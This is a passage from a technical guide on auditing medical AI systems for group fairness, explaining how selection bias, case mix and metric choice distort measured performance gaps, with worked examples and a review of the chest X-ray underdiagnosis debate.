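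The same thing can happen with a demographic group instead of a condition. If members of one group go to hospital only when they are very ill, the hospital's data will include sicker patients from that group than from others, even if the groups are equally healthy in the population. An auditor might then conclude that the system does badly with that group when it does badly with severe illness in general, or that it does well with the group when the cases are just easier to detect. The electrocardiogram models that Schubert and colleagues tested went wrong for a similar reason.

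To detect Berkson's bias, auditors need some information about people who weren't admitted, even if it is only a survey or a disease registry.

### The researchers' own exclusions

Researchers usually remove some of the remaining patients, often for good reasons. At Stanford, Preiksaitis and colleagues left out the resuscitation area, where staff treat patients in immediate danger, because doctors there write notes differently. They also left out patients whose care passed from one senior doctor to another. Both choices made writing times easier to compare, but patients who stay through a change of shift often have complicated cases. Anyone who reused the data to audit a scribe's accuracy would be leaving out the same patients.

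Minimum sample sizes can exclude whole groups from an audit. Ginjala and colleagues calculated error rates only for groups with at least 50 recordings. This avoids unreliable estimates, but they couldn't report a rarer accent as the one the system serves worst, however badly it performed. Metzger and colleagues considered 39 sets of recordings and kept four, partly because many didn't identify the speakers' accents or lacked native speakers for comparison.

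### A flow diagram for each group

Medical researchers often publish a participant flow diagram, a chart that shows how many people entered a study, how many dropped out at each stage and why. Godsey and colleagues used one to show how they sorted patients by consent. Most of these diagrams give only totals, but a fairness audit needs a separate column for each group.

The invented example below starts with 1,000 ill people in each of two groups. Each percentage is the share of people from the row above who remain.

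| Step | Group A | Group B | B's rate / A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people in the area | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
| Sought care | 850 (85%) | 700 (70%) | 0.82 |
| Attended | 800 (94%) | 630 (90%) | 0.96 |
| Seen where software was in use | 500 (63%) | 315 (50%) | 0.80 |
| Recorded | 200 (40%) | 110 (35%) | 0.87 |
| Usable transcript | 190 (95%) | 99 (90%) | 0.95 |
| Complete record | 133 (70%) | 54 (55%) | 0.78 |
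| Kept after exclusions | 120 (90%) | 45 (83%) | 0.92 |

Only 12% of ill people in group A and 4.5% of those in group B reach the audit, so an ill person in group B is 0.375 times as likely to be included as one in group A. The difference at each of the seven steps is modest, and the lowest ratio of group B's rate to group A's is 0.78, but the seven ratios multiply to 0.375.

Both groups lose the largest share of their remaining members when clinicians decide which visits to record (60% in group A and 65% in group B), but incomplete records produce the largest relative difference between the groups, as the last column shows. Auditors could reduce the loss from incomplete records without waiting for the hospital to change anything, for instance by keeping patients with missing fields and scoring them separately.

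The first two rows require surveys or disease registries. For the later rows, appointment systems show who attended, software logs show which visits clinicians recorded, and auditors can count everyone their own code removes. Every row must use the same unit, so if the early rows count people, the later ones should count people with at least one recorded visit.

Each box should give the count and, where possible, the average age and a measure of severity. In the Stanford emergency department, a diagram split by language would have looked nearly balanced at the recording step, and only the urgency figures would have shown that the sickest patients were dropping out of the data.

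Auditors should write "unknown" in any row they can't fill, instead of starting the diagram at the first row they can fill. Ferracane and Konam, who audited 5,000 conversations, could have taken each group's share of the population from official statistics, but they would have had to write "unknown" in almost every row between that one and the recordings.

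## Calculating how selection changes a measured gap

A flow diagram shows how many ill people from each group reach the data. To calculate how the missing people change the measured gap, auditors also need to know whether the system works better for ill people in the data than for those missing from it.

### The right scores with the wrong weights

A group's sensitivity is an average over its ill members, some of whom are easier to detect than others. Divide them into strata, such as mild and severe illness, and define three quantities for each stratum k of group a:

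- s(a,k) is the system's sensitivity in the stratum.
- c(a,k) is the stratum's share of all the group's cases.
- r(a,k) is the share of the stratum's cases that reach the data.

The true sensitivity weights each stratum by its share of all cases:

true sensitivity = Σ c(a,k) × s(a,k)

The audit covers only recorded cases (S=1), so it measures

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=a, S=1) = Σ P(k | Y=1, A=a, S=1) × P(Ŷ=1 | k, Y=1, A=a, S=1)

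The first factor is the stratum's share of the group's recorded cases. It equals c(a,k) × r(a,k), divided by the sum of that product over all strata. The second factor equals s(a,k) as long as recorded and unrecorded cases in the same stratum are equally easy to detect. This gives

measured sensitivity = Σ [c(a,k) × r(a,k) × s(a,k)] / Σ [c(a,k) × r(a,k)]

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 ill people, half with mild illness and half with severe illness. The system finds 60% of mild cases and 90% of severe cases in group A, but 50% of mild cases and 80% of severe cases in group B. Its true sensitivity is therefore 75% in group A and 65% in group B, a gap of 10 points. In group A, 80% of both mild and severe cases are included in the audit data. In group B, 80% of severe cases are included but only 20% of mild ones, perhaps because people in that group see a doctor only when they feel very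 ill.

| | Mild | Severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: recorded cases | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Group A: recorded cases that the system finds | 240 | 360 | 600 |
| Group B: recorded cases | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Group B: recorded cases that the system finds | 50 | 320 | 370 |

Group A scores 600/800 = 0.75, which is correct because its recorded cases have the same mix as all its cases. Group B scores 370/500 = 0.74 because severe cases make up 80% of its recorded cases but only half of all its cases. The measured gap is one percentage point, with a 95% interval from about four points in group B's favour to six points in group A's, which excludes the true gap of ten points.

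The audit missed the people the system serves worst. The system would find only 56% of group B's 500 unrecorded cases, 400 of which are mild.

The scores within each stratum are still correct. An auditor who knew how ill each patient was would see a ten-point gap among mild cases and the same gap among severe cases. If a survey showed that half of group B's cases were mild, the auditor could reweight the scores to recover the correct average.

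Inclusion rates affect a group's score only through their ratio. If 8% of group B's severe cases and 2% of its mild cases reached the data, the group would still score 0.74. The next table varies this ratio while group A stays at 0.75.

| Chance that a severe case in group B reaches the data, compared with a mild one | Group B's measured sensitivity | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as high | 0.56 | 19 points |
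| The same | 0.65 | 10 points |
| 2 times as high | 0.70 | 5 points |
| 4 times as high | 0.74 | 1 point |
| 5 times as high | 0.75 | None |
| 10 times as high | 0.77 | 2 points in group B's favour |

A ratio of two is enough to halve the measured gap. The first row shows the opposite error, where severe cases are missing and the gap looks nearly twice as large as it is. This could happen with recorded conversations, because doctors in the Stanford emergency department used the scribe less often for more urgent patients.

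### A gap where none exists

Now suppose the system works equally well in both groups, finding 60% of mild cases and 90% of severe ones. Both groups have a true sensitivity of 0.75. If the data include the same people as before, group A's measured sensitivity is still 0.75, but group B's is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.84.

The auditors would report that the system performs nine points better for group B, and with 800 and 500 cases the difference would be statistically significant. A developer who responded by making the system more sensitive only for group A would create a real gap that disadvantages group B.

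The error in a group's score has a simple form:

measured sensitivity − true sensitivity = Cov(r, s) / mean(r)

This is the formula that linked scores per visit to scores per attender, with the inclusion rate in place of the number of visits. The covariance is taken over all the group's cases and is positive when easier cases are more likely to be included in the data. For group B, the covariance is 0.045 and the mean inclusion rate is 0.5, so the measured score is 0.045 / 0.5 = 0.09 too high.

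The measured gap is wrong when selection shifts the two groups' scores by different amounts. If group A also lost 80% of its mild cases and 20% of its severe ones, the original system would score 0.84 in group A and 0.74 in group B. Both scores would be nine points too high, so the gap would be correct.

Equal inclusion rates don't guarantee that the measured gap matches the true one. Suppose the system finds 40% of mild cases and 90% of severe ones in group B, and the group's whole disadvantage is in mild cases. The true gap is still ten points (0.75 against 0.65). If 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones reach the data in both groups, the scores are 0.84 and 0.80, and the gap shrinks to four points. Auditors who find that both groups lost patients at the same rates still need to check where the system's errors are concentrated.

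### Which cases are easier to detect

Medical researchers call the variation in a test's performance between different kinds of patients the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that it arises because many diseases vary by degree and every test has some error. Patients near the cut-off for a diagnosis are therefore the easiest to misclassify.

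For example, if the cut-off for diabetes is a fasting blood glucose of 7.0 mmol/L and the test's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 mmol/L, the test will detect a person whose true level is 7.2 about 66% of the time and a person whose true level is 8.0 about 98%. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* makes the same argument about examining stomach tissue under a microscope for the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*.

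Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. The test's sensitivity was 85% in one and 98% in the other, because fewer people in the second were close to the cut-off. A dataset can therefore have the right share of ill people and still contain cases that are too easy to detect.

Patients further along in the health system are not always easier to diagnose. In *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025) compared 13 tests in patients referred to a specialist and patients not yet referred. They drew on 156 studies, none of which they chose for any connection with AI.

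All seven signs and symptoms in the study had higher sensitivity before referral, although sensitivity is usually expected to be higher afterwards, when symptoms are more pronounced. The largest difference was 30 points, for fits of coughing as a sign of whooping cough. One possible reason is that family doctors recognise and treat the typical cases themselves, so specialists see more of the unusual ones. The expected pattern held for ultrasound for sinus infections, whose sensitivity was 22 points higher in referred patients, and for a stool test for bowel disease, whose sensitivity was 7 or 11 points higher, depending on the cut-off.

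Most of the differences for signs and symptoms were uncertain, with overlapping confidence intervals, and the two settings also differ in equipment and expertise. Even so, auditors can't predict the direction of the error just from knowing that a dataset contains sicker patients. They need to check whether the system finds those patients more easily.

### How prevalence moves the predictive values

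Sensitivity depends only on ill people, so it doesn't matter to this score how many healthy people reach the data. Positive predictive value and the false omission rate mix the two, which makes them depend on prevalence. Let p be the prevalence, s the sensitivity and t the specificity, the share of healthy people whom the system correctly leaves unflagged. Then

false omission rate = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)t]

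positive predictive value = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − t)]

With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, the scores change as follows:

| Prevalence in the data | False omission rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.81) = 2.4% | 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09) = 47% |
| 30% | 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.63) = 8.7% | 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07) = 77% |

The false omission rate more than triples, although the system separates ill from healthy people equally well in both rows.

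When sensitivity is high, a small change in it can also produce a proportionally large change in the false omission rate, because that rate depends on the share of cases missed. At a prevalence of 10% and a specificity of 0.90, if sensitivity falls from 0.98 to 0.95, the system misses five cases per hundred instead of two, and the false omission rate rises from 0.25% to 0.61%. The same three-point fall from 0.80 to 0.77 raises the rate only from 2.4% to 2.8%. For very accurate systems, a ratio of false omission rates can therefore look alarming even when the sensitivities are close.

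Putting the right prevalence into these formulas isn't always enough. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor considering a test for bacterial infections, which affect about 10% of the practice's patients with coughs and colds. One study compared hospital patients who had definite infections with people from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97%, so a positive result would mean a 78% chance of infection. A second study tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which lower that chance to 50%. Both calculations use the same prevalence, so the whole difference comes from the kinds of patients studied.

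### What inclusion depends on

The damage to each score depends on what determines whether a person reaches the data. *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) sets out four possibilities, using names from the statistics of missing data:

- Missing completely at random: everyone has the same chance of inclusion.
- Missing at random: the chance depends on a person's features and group.
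- Missing at random-class: the chance depends only on the outcome, such as whether the person is ill.
- Missing not at random: the chance may depend on any combination of features, group and outcome.

In an audit, it helps to consider group and features separately and see how each pattern of selection changes the scores. The next table extends the original example. Each group now has 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 are ill, and the system raises false alarms for 10% of healthy people in both groups. Severe illness causes strong symptoms, which people with mild or no illness don't have.

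| Inclusion depends on | Who reaches the data | Sensitivity, A and B | False omission rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everyone | 0.75 and 0.65 | 3.0% and 4.1% |
| Group | 80% of A, 20% of B | 0.75 and 0.65 | 3.0% and 4.1% |
| Features | In both groups, 80% of people with strong symptoms and 20% of the rest | 0.84 and 0.74 | 4.7% and 7.4% |
| Features and group | 80% of A; in B, 80% of people with strong symptoms and 20% of the rest | 0.75 and 0.74 | 3.0% and 7.4% |
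| Outcome | In both groups, 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy | 0.75 and 0.65 | 11.0% and 14.7% |
| Outcome and group | 80% of A; in B, 40% of the ill and 80% of the healthy | 0.75 and 0.65 | 3.0% and 2.1% |

When inclusion depends only on group, each group's records are a representative sample of that group, so its scores are correct on average, though the smaller group's scores are less precise.

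Selection by features can distort all the scores. In this example, it happens to preserve the gap in sensitivity when the same selection rule applies to both groups. When the rule applies only to group B, the gap in sensitivity nearly vanishes, while group B's false omission rate rises to about 2.5 times group A's, compared with 1.4 times in the population.

Selection by outcome does not bias sensitivity or the false positive rate, because the ill people in the data are typical of all ill people and the healthy are typical of all healthy people. A study can therefore enrol every patient with a rare disease but only a sample of healthy people and still measure sensitivity correctly. The false omission rates are much too high, though, and the difference between the groups grows from 1.1 percentage points to 3.7. The ratio of the two rates barely changes, because the selection multiplies the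 odds of illness by the same factor in both groups.

If inclusion depends on outcome and group together, that protection disappears. Sensitivity is still correct, but the false omission rate now makes group B look better served than group A, so an audit that reported only that rate would reach the wrong conclusion. This kind of selection could occur if ill people in group B avoid doctors because they fear the cost, however severe their illness.

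Some audits check whether the system flags an equal share of each group, a criterion called demographic parity. *How to be fair?* (2024) proves that if selection affects only one group, a model that flags equal shares in the population won't generally do so in the selected data. In the last row of the table, the difference in the share flagged grows from 1.0 to 3.6 percentage points.

Fawkes and colleagues calculated how much each fairness metric could change in the worst case on 14 datasets with several kinds of bias, including selection. Demographic parity could change least and predictive parity most, mainly because the metrics have different denominators. If 5% of a population is missing from the data, the share flagged can be wrong by at most five percentage points. But if 10% of the population is ill, the missing 5% could include half of all the ill people, so sensitivity could be wrong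 by far more. The robustness of demographic parity is of limited use in medicine because demographic parity ignores whether the flagged patients are ill.

Real selection often depends on features, group and outcome at once, and then none of these scores is safe.

### Models trained on the selected data

So far, selection has affected only the audit. But developers often train models on the same kind of records, so selection can also change the system. Pfohl and colleagues worked out what happens when a developer fits the best possible model to selected data and then applies it to the full population.

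They looked at whether two properties, calibration and sufficiency, would carry over. A model is calibrated if the risks it assigns match the actual rates of illness, so that 20% of patients assigned a 20% risk turn out to be ill. It satisfies sufficiency if patients with the same score have the same actual risk in every group, even when that risk differs from the assigned one. The results below are for models that use the patient's group as an input.

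| Inclusion depends on | Calibrated in each group | Same score means same risk |
|---|---|---|
| Group, features or both | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome only | No | Yes |
| Outcome and group | No | No |
| Outcome and features | No | No |

The first row holds because people with the same features and group have the same risk whether or not they are included in the data. A model that has learned this risk correctly will also predict it correctly in the population, although its average performance may change because the population has a different mix of patients.

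When inclusion depends on the outcome, the data give the wrong risk:

odds of illness in the data = odds in the population × (inclusion rate of the ill / inclusion rate of the healthy)

Pfohl and colleagues tested this in simulations, training models on 50,000 selected records and testing them on 20,000 from the full population. In one simulation, the training data included 80% of people with the outcome and 40% of people without it, which doubled the odds of the outcome in those data. A perfectly fitted model would give a person with a true risk of 20% a score of 33%, regardless of group.

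In one scenario, the data included 80% of people without the outcome in both groups, but only 50% of those with the outcome in the first group and 25% in the second. Two people with a true risk of 20%, one from each group, would then receive scores of 13.5% and 7.2%. A hospital that treated everyone who scored above 10% would treat the first person but not the second. The calibration curves in the simulations agreed with the theory.

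An audit on the same selected data would miss this problem, because 13.5% and 7.2% are the correct risks there.

Equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates seldom carry over to the population. Pfohl and colleagues say they are guaranteed only when illness produces the same features in every group, the model doesn't use the patient's group, and inclusion doesn't depend on group. The last condition seems stricter than necessary. If ill people have the same features in every group, and healthy people do too, any rule based on features alone has equal error rates across groups, whatever its training data.

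These results assume that the developer has enough data to learn every risk exactly. The first row of the table is a best case, because a real model may do badly on kinds of patients who are rare in its training data, even when inclusion depends only on features.

### How much performance falls in simulations

In *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024) measured how much worse models perform when their training data leave out some patients. They trained neural networks on selected patients, then compared the AUC for those patients with the AUC for everyone.

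They used one synthetic dataset and two real ones, a US telephone survey about diabetes and Mexican government records of COVID-19. For the real datasets, they simulated the selection because the outcomes of people missing from the data are unknown. They varied the share of patients excluded and the share with the outcome from 5% to 40%, used between 1,000 and 25,000 records, and averaged the results for each setting over ten runs.

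| Dataset | Average fall in AUC | Largest fall | Difference between selected and excluded patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | More than 7% | 22% | 43% to 56% |
| COVID-19 | 2% | More than 6% | 5% to 8% |
| Diabetes | 3% | More than 10% | 15% to 33% |

The last column comes from three models that already included a correction for selection. On the synthetic data, these models performed nearly perfectly on selected patients and close to chance on excluded ones.

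The synthetic results are so severe largely because of how Chauhan and colleagues selected patients. They describe their study as being about selection based on features, but their synthetic rule also used the outcome. It selected patients who either had the outcome or had a weighted sum of features above a threshold, but not both. A sum above the threshold therefore always meant no outcome among selected patients and always meant the outcome among excluded ones. A model could learn this pattern and be right about every selected patient but wrong about every excluded one, though few real hospitals would produce data like this.

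In the two real datasets, inclusion depended only on features, and the average fall was much smaller. This agrees with the theory that a model can still learn the right risks under this kind of selection. Chauhan and colleagues also point out that losing some patients does no harm if they are easy cases that the model would have classified correctly anyway.

The 22% figure came from settings in which few patients were missing and the outcome was common, so it doesn't show that the damage grows with the number of patients excluded. The study also measured overall performance and didn't compare demographic groups. To estimate a fairness gap from its results, an auditor would need to know how many of the excluded patients belonged to each group.

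In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) trained models to predict high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes using MIMIC-IV, a set of emergency patients' records from one American hospital. They tested them on All of Us, a US research programme with more than 600,000 participants. The models made larger errors in this broader group. The same happened when the researchers simulated selection within All of Us, using traits such as income and insurance to decide who was included in the training data.

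Liu and colleagues searched for prediction tasks in which performance fell far enough to study, so their results show that such falls occur but not how often. All of Us also consists of volunteers, and its records differ from the hospital's in more than which patients they include. Some of the extra error could come from how the two sources define and record a diagnosis.

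## Deciding whether a gap comes from the model or the mix of patients

Suppose an audit finds that a system misses more of the ill patients in one group than in another, and that selection doesn't explain the difference. The system may produce different results for similar patients depending on their group, or it may be consistent across groups but miss more patients in one because their illness is harder to detect, for example because more of them have mild disease.

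The remedy depends on the cause. A developer can retrain a model that reads one group's images badly, but retraining won't make early disease easy to see. In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) tested methods for reducing bias on synthetic datasets, each with one known fault. The method designed for that fault generally narrowed the gap. On a real task, predicting strokes in patients with an irregular heartbeat, the results varied widely, and some combinations of methods didn't help or made things worse.

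### Why the best possible model can score groups differently

A hypothetical disease has signs that are either clear or faint. In both groups, 60% of people with clear signs are ill, as are 5% of people with faint signs. The best possible model gives each person the matching risk, 60% or 5%. If the hospital flags anyone whose risk is above 30%, it flags everyone with clear signs and nobody with faint ones.

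| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear signs (all flagged) | 200 people, 120 ill | 100 people, 60 ill |
| Faint signs (none flagged) | 800 people, 40 ill | 900 people, 45 ill |
| Sensitivity | 120/160 = 75% | 60/105 = 57% |
| False positive rate | 80/840 = 9.5% | 40/895 = 4.5% |

The system treats identical patients identically, and no other model could predict the disease better from these signs. Yet its sensitivity is 18 points lower in group B. A bigger or more representative dataset wouldn't change that.

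Pfohl and colleagues examined several ways groups can differ and found that, in each case, even the best possible model may perform better for some groups than for others. They conclude that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness when the groups' health really differs.

### How a controlled evaluation works

To find out how much of a gap a particular difference between groups explains, Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled evaluation:

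1. Choose a control variable, V, that might explain the gap, such as the clarity of the signs.
2. Weight everyone in the data so that V has the same distribution as in the group of interest, a. Each person's weight is proportional to P(A=a | V), the share of people with the same value of V who belong to that group.
3. Compute the system's score on the weighted population.
4. Subtract this from the group's actual score: T(a) = actual score − weighted population's score.
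5. Calculate a confidence interval for T(a). If T(a) clearly differs from zero, V doesn't fully explain the group's result.

In the example, group B has 100 of the 300 people with clear signs and 900 of the 1,700 with faint signs, so the weights are 0.33 and 0.53. The weighted population has 180 × 0.33 = 60 ill people with clear signs and 85 × 0.53 = 45 with faint signs. Its sensitivity is 60/105 = 57%, the same as group B's, so T is zero and the mix of signs explains the whole gap.

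Now suppose the system also misreads some clear signs in group B and flags only 48 of the 60 ill people who have them. Group B's sensitivity falls to 48/105 = 46%, while sensitivity in the weighted population is 56/105 = 53%. T is about −8 points, which the mix of signs can't explain.

This figure understates group B's disadvantage relative to group A, because the weighted population includes group B. If auditors weight only group A's members to match group B, they get a sensitivity of 57%, 11 points above group B's 46%. Group A's unweighted sensitivity is 75%, so the full gap is 29 points, of which 18 come from the mix of signs and 11 from the model.

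Which variable to control for depends on how the groups differ. The table applies to models that don't use the patient's group as an input.

| How the groups differ | What explains a gap in performance |
|---|---|
| The same features mean the same risk, but some features are more common in one group | Features |
| The illness produces the same features in every group, but is more common in one | Outcome |
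| The same features mean different risks, and the illness also looks different | Neither alone |

In the last case, controlling for the risk score can still explain the gap, but only if the model predicts as well as possible for each group. This tests for sufficiency (the same score means the same risk in every group). Controlling for the outcome removes the effect of prevalence from positive predictive value and the false omission rate but leaves sensitivity unchanged.

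Auditors seldom know in advance which row applies, but the evaluation can help them find out. If a gap remains after they control for all of the model's features, patients with the same features probably have different risks depending on their group.

### What the experiments found, and when the method misleads

Pfohl and colleagues' simulations largely agreed with the theory. Controlling for features removed the differences in prediction error between groups when patients with the same features had the same risk whatever their group. Controlling for the outcome removed them only when the groups differed solely in prevalence and the model did not use the patient's group.

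They then used US census survey data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance, and compared performance across racial and ethnic groups. Features explained more of the performance differences for income than for insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the insurance model improved its predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the other features weren't related to insurance in the same way in every group. Neither task involved medical diagnosis, and nobody knows the true causes of the differences in these data, so the results demonstrate the method more than they test it.

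Pfohl and colleagues warn that the method can mislead when a model fits the data poorly. Suppose a disease causes a cough in some people and a rash in others, and rashes are more common in group B. A model trained mostly on group A might not learn that the rash is a sign of the disease, so it would miss everyone who has one. Controlling for symptoms would then attribute the whole gap to the mix of patients, because the model performs equally badly on people with a rash in both groups, even though a better model would narrow the gap.

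Another problem arises when features reveal a patient's group, because few patients in different groups are then similar enough to compare. Controlling for all the features can make almost any gap seem to come from the mix of patients. Chest X-rays reveal a lot about a patient's group. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted patients' traits from an X-ray model's internal features, with an AUC of 0.92 for being female, 0.94 for being aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for being Black. Controlling for a few recorded variables, such as age, avoids much of this problem but doesn't account for other differences between patients.

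### The dispute over chest X-rays

Researchers have argued over this question in public since 2021, when Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, reported that X-ray models more often missed disease in under-served groups. They used 707,626 images from three American collections:

- MIMIC-CXR, with 371,858 images from a Boston hospital.
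- CheXpert, with 223,648 images from Stanford.
- ChestX-ray14, with 112,120 images from the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of ill patients whose images the models labeled "no finding". This equals one minus sensitivity. In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, Black patients, Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and those on Medicaid. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. For example, Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women.

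Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert. In the NIH images, the highest rates were among men and patients over 80, but few patients were over 80, and that hospital admits only people with illnesses its researchers are studying. The label also covers 10.0% of CheXpert but 53.8% of the NIH images, according to *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*.

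Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. If the models had simply been less accurate for these groups, they should have made more errors of both kinds. The researchers concluded that the models labeled these patients healthy too often.

Their results also depend heavily on the metric. Among patients the models labelled "no finding", women were less likely to be ill than men, and younger people less likely than older people. The models favoured women and younger people on this metric, the false omission rate, because these groups had less disease.

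Selection also limits the findings on race. The Boston hospital's data included race and insurance only for patients who had been admitted to intensive care, so those comparisons left out about 100,000 images. This makes it doubtful, at least for race, that the collections represented each hospital's patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues assumed the collections were representative and didn't expect selection bias.

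### The objections of 2022

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argued that the study couldn't separate bias in the models from bias in the data. Their first point was about case mix. In CheXpert, the share of women with no finding varied widely by age and race:

| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women over 40 | 7% | 9% | 9% |
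| Women under 40 | 15% | 14% | 21% |

A model can learn that young patients are usually healthy and predict lower risks for them. If the hospital uses one threshold for everyone, the model will then miss more disease in young patients and raise fewer false alarms, as in the example of clear and faint signs. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this pattern.

The second point was that the researchers had split each collection at random, so any disease that doctors had missed in under-served groups was mislabelled in both the training and test images. A model that copied the doctors' mistakes would therefore look fair, and one that corrected them would look biased.

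Bernhardt and colleagues saw a contradiction in the claim that models copied doctors' underdiagnosis. The measured gap can be trusted only if the test labels are correct, but then the training labels should be correct too, and the model can't have learned its bias from them. This objection is strong, but it doesn't rule out other faults in the models, such as learning too little about a small group. Wrong labels also don't easily explain the reported pattern, since a model that corrected the doctors' mistakes would seem to overdiagnose the under-served group, and the study found underdiagnosis.

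The labels were also noisy because software had extracted them from radiologists' reports. On a sample that radiologists had checked, the software's F1 score for "no finding" was as low as 0.76.

In a second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen, Liu and their co-authors (2022) also called on researchers to account for other differences between groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both letters in *Nature Medicine* that year.

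Their original paper had already argued that if a model misses more disease in one group because the disease is rarer there, its ill members are still at a disadvantage. They also doubted that separate thresholds would solve the problem. Thresholds for small groups would be imprecise, race has unclear boundaries, and making both error rates equal could require deliberately worsening the results for one group.

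### Matching the patients

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tested the case-mix explanation on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They set one threshold for all patients, then resampled the test images so that racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease rates. The table shows the results for "no finding" and for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs.

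| Error | White, original | White, resampled | Black, original | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients labelled "no finding", CheXpert | 20% | 20% | 23% | 20% |
| Ill patients labelled "no finding", MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 20% | 25% | 21% |
| Effusions missed, CheXpert | 23% | 22% | 29% | 28% |
| Effusions missed, MIMIC-CXR | 16% | 15% | 21% | 20% |

Resampling removed nearly all of the gap between Black and White patients for "no finding" but left the gap for effusions unchanged. So differences in age and disease rates seem to account for most of the "no finding" gap, but not the effusion gap.

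Glocker and colleagues also tested each collection with a model trained on the other. The underdiagnosis rates for "no finding" barely changed, and the rate for Black patients in MIMIC-CXR was 25% with either model. They took this to suggest that the gaps came from the test patients rather than from what each model had learned. This is weaker evidence than the resampling, because both models could have learned the same mistakes from their training sets.

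The results for effusions are harder to interpret. In CheXpert, the model was somewhat worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones among Black patients than among White patients (AUC 0.85 against 0.87 after resampling). In MIMIC-CXR, it was slightly better for Black patients (0.90 against 0.89) but flagged too few of them at the common threshold. Case mix could still contribute to these differences, because the resampling didn't match patients on the size of the effusion, and small effusions are harder to see.

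Later work also showed a gap in detecting effusions. In a 2023 study by Glocker, newer models did 10.7% to 11.6% worse at this task for Black patients than the average across groups, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

The resampled results also look more precise than they are. Resampling narrowed the 95% interval for the share of effusions found in Black patients in CheXpert from 68–74% to 71–73%, although it only repeated existing images.

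Overall, the resampling supports Bernhardt and colleagues' first objection for "no finding", but the model still missed those cases. Black patients in CheXpert were on average about eight years younger than White patients, so if a model misses more disease in younger people, more Black patients at that hospital will go undiagnosed.

### Changing the model or the reader

Another way to separate the model from the case mix is to keep the patients the same and change the model. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) describes models first trained on synthetic X-rays. These models had smaller underdiagnosis gaps between groups defined by sex and age on all four test collections. On images from outside the training data, the performance gap between the best- and worst-served groups was 16.0% smaller on average, while overall AUC rose by 7.3%. Because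 the patients were the same, the part of the gap that disappeared must have come from the models, but the rest could have come from either the models or the case mix.

Yang and colleagues compared a model with three radiologists who read the same 666 CheXpert images. The correct labels also came from radiologists, which avoids relying on software-made labels. For all three conditions in the main comparison, the model had larger gaps between groups defined by sex, age and race than the radiologists did. If some patients' images had been harder for everyone to read, the radiologists should have had similar gaps.

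This is good evidence that case mix isn't the whole explanation, but the size of the difference is uncertain. If the test set had the same racial mix as the full collection, only about 36 images came from Black patients, and even fewer showed any one condition. The paper reports p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which are implausible for so few images. They probably come from treating 1,000 resampled estimates as independent results.

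Some recent papers still report only unadjusted gaps, and their choice of metric can make those gaps harder to interpret. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports gaps in CheXpert of 1.6 points by sex, 4.1 by age and 8.7 by race. It uses the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on positive predictive value and therefore on prevalence. Prevalence varied substantially by race, so some or all of the racial gap could exist even if the model detected disease equally well in every group.

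The same paper found that radiologists seldom disagreed about the labels and concluded that wrong labels were probably not a major cause of the gaps. But low disagreement rules out only some kinds of error, because radiologists who all miss the same disease will still agree.

AUC doesn't depend directly on prevalence, but comparing a group's AUC with the overall AUC can make the group look worse served than it is. In *CLARiTy* (2025), a model tested on 25,595 NIH images had an AUC of 0.749 for patients under 40 and between 0.795 and 0.805 for the older age bands. All of these are below the overall AUC of 0.808, probably because the overall AUC also rises when the model ranks older patients, who are more often ill, above younger ones.

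### When adjustment hides harm

Auditors can also adjust for too much. Suppose a system finds 85% of cases at well-equipped clinics and 65% at other clinics, regardless of the patient's group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases seen at well-equipped clinics | 80% | 30% |
| Share seen at other clinics | 20% | 70% |
| Overall sensitivity | 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 65% = 81% | 0.3 × 85% + 0.7 × 65% = 71% |

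The unadjusted gap is ten points, and controlling for clinic type reduces it to zero. The adjusted figure correctly shows that the system treats patients at the same clinic alike. But if group B's patients go to worse-equipped clinics because they lack insurance or live far from a better one, the ten points are part of the harm that unequal access causes. An audit that reported only the adjusted gap would find nothing wrong, although the system misses ten more of every 100 ill people in group B.

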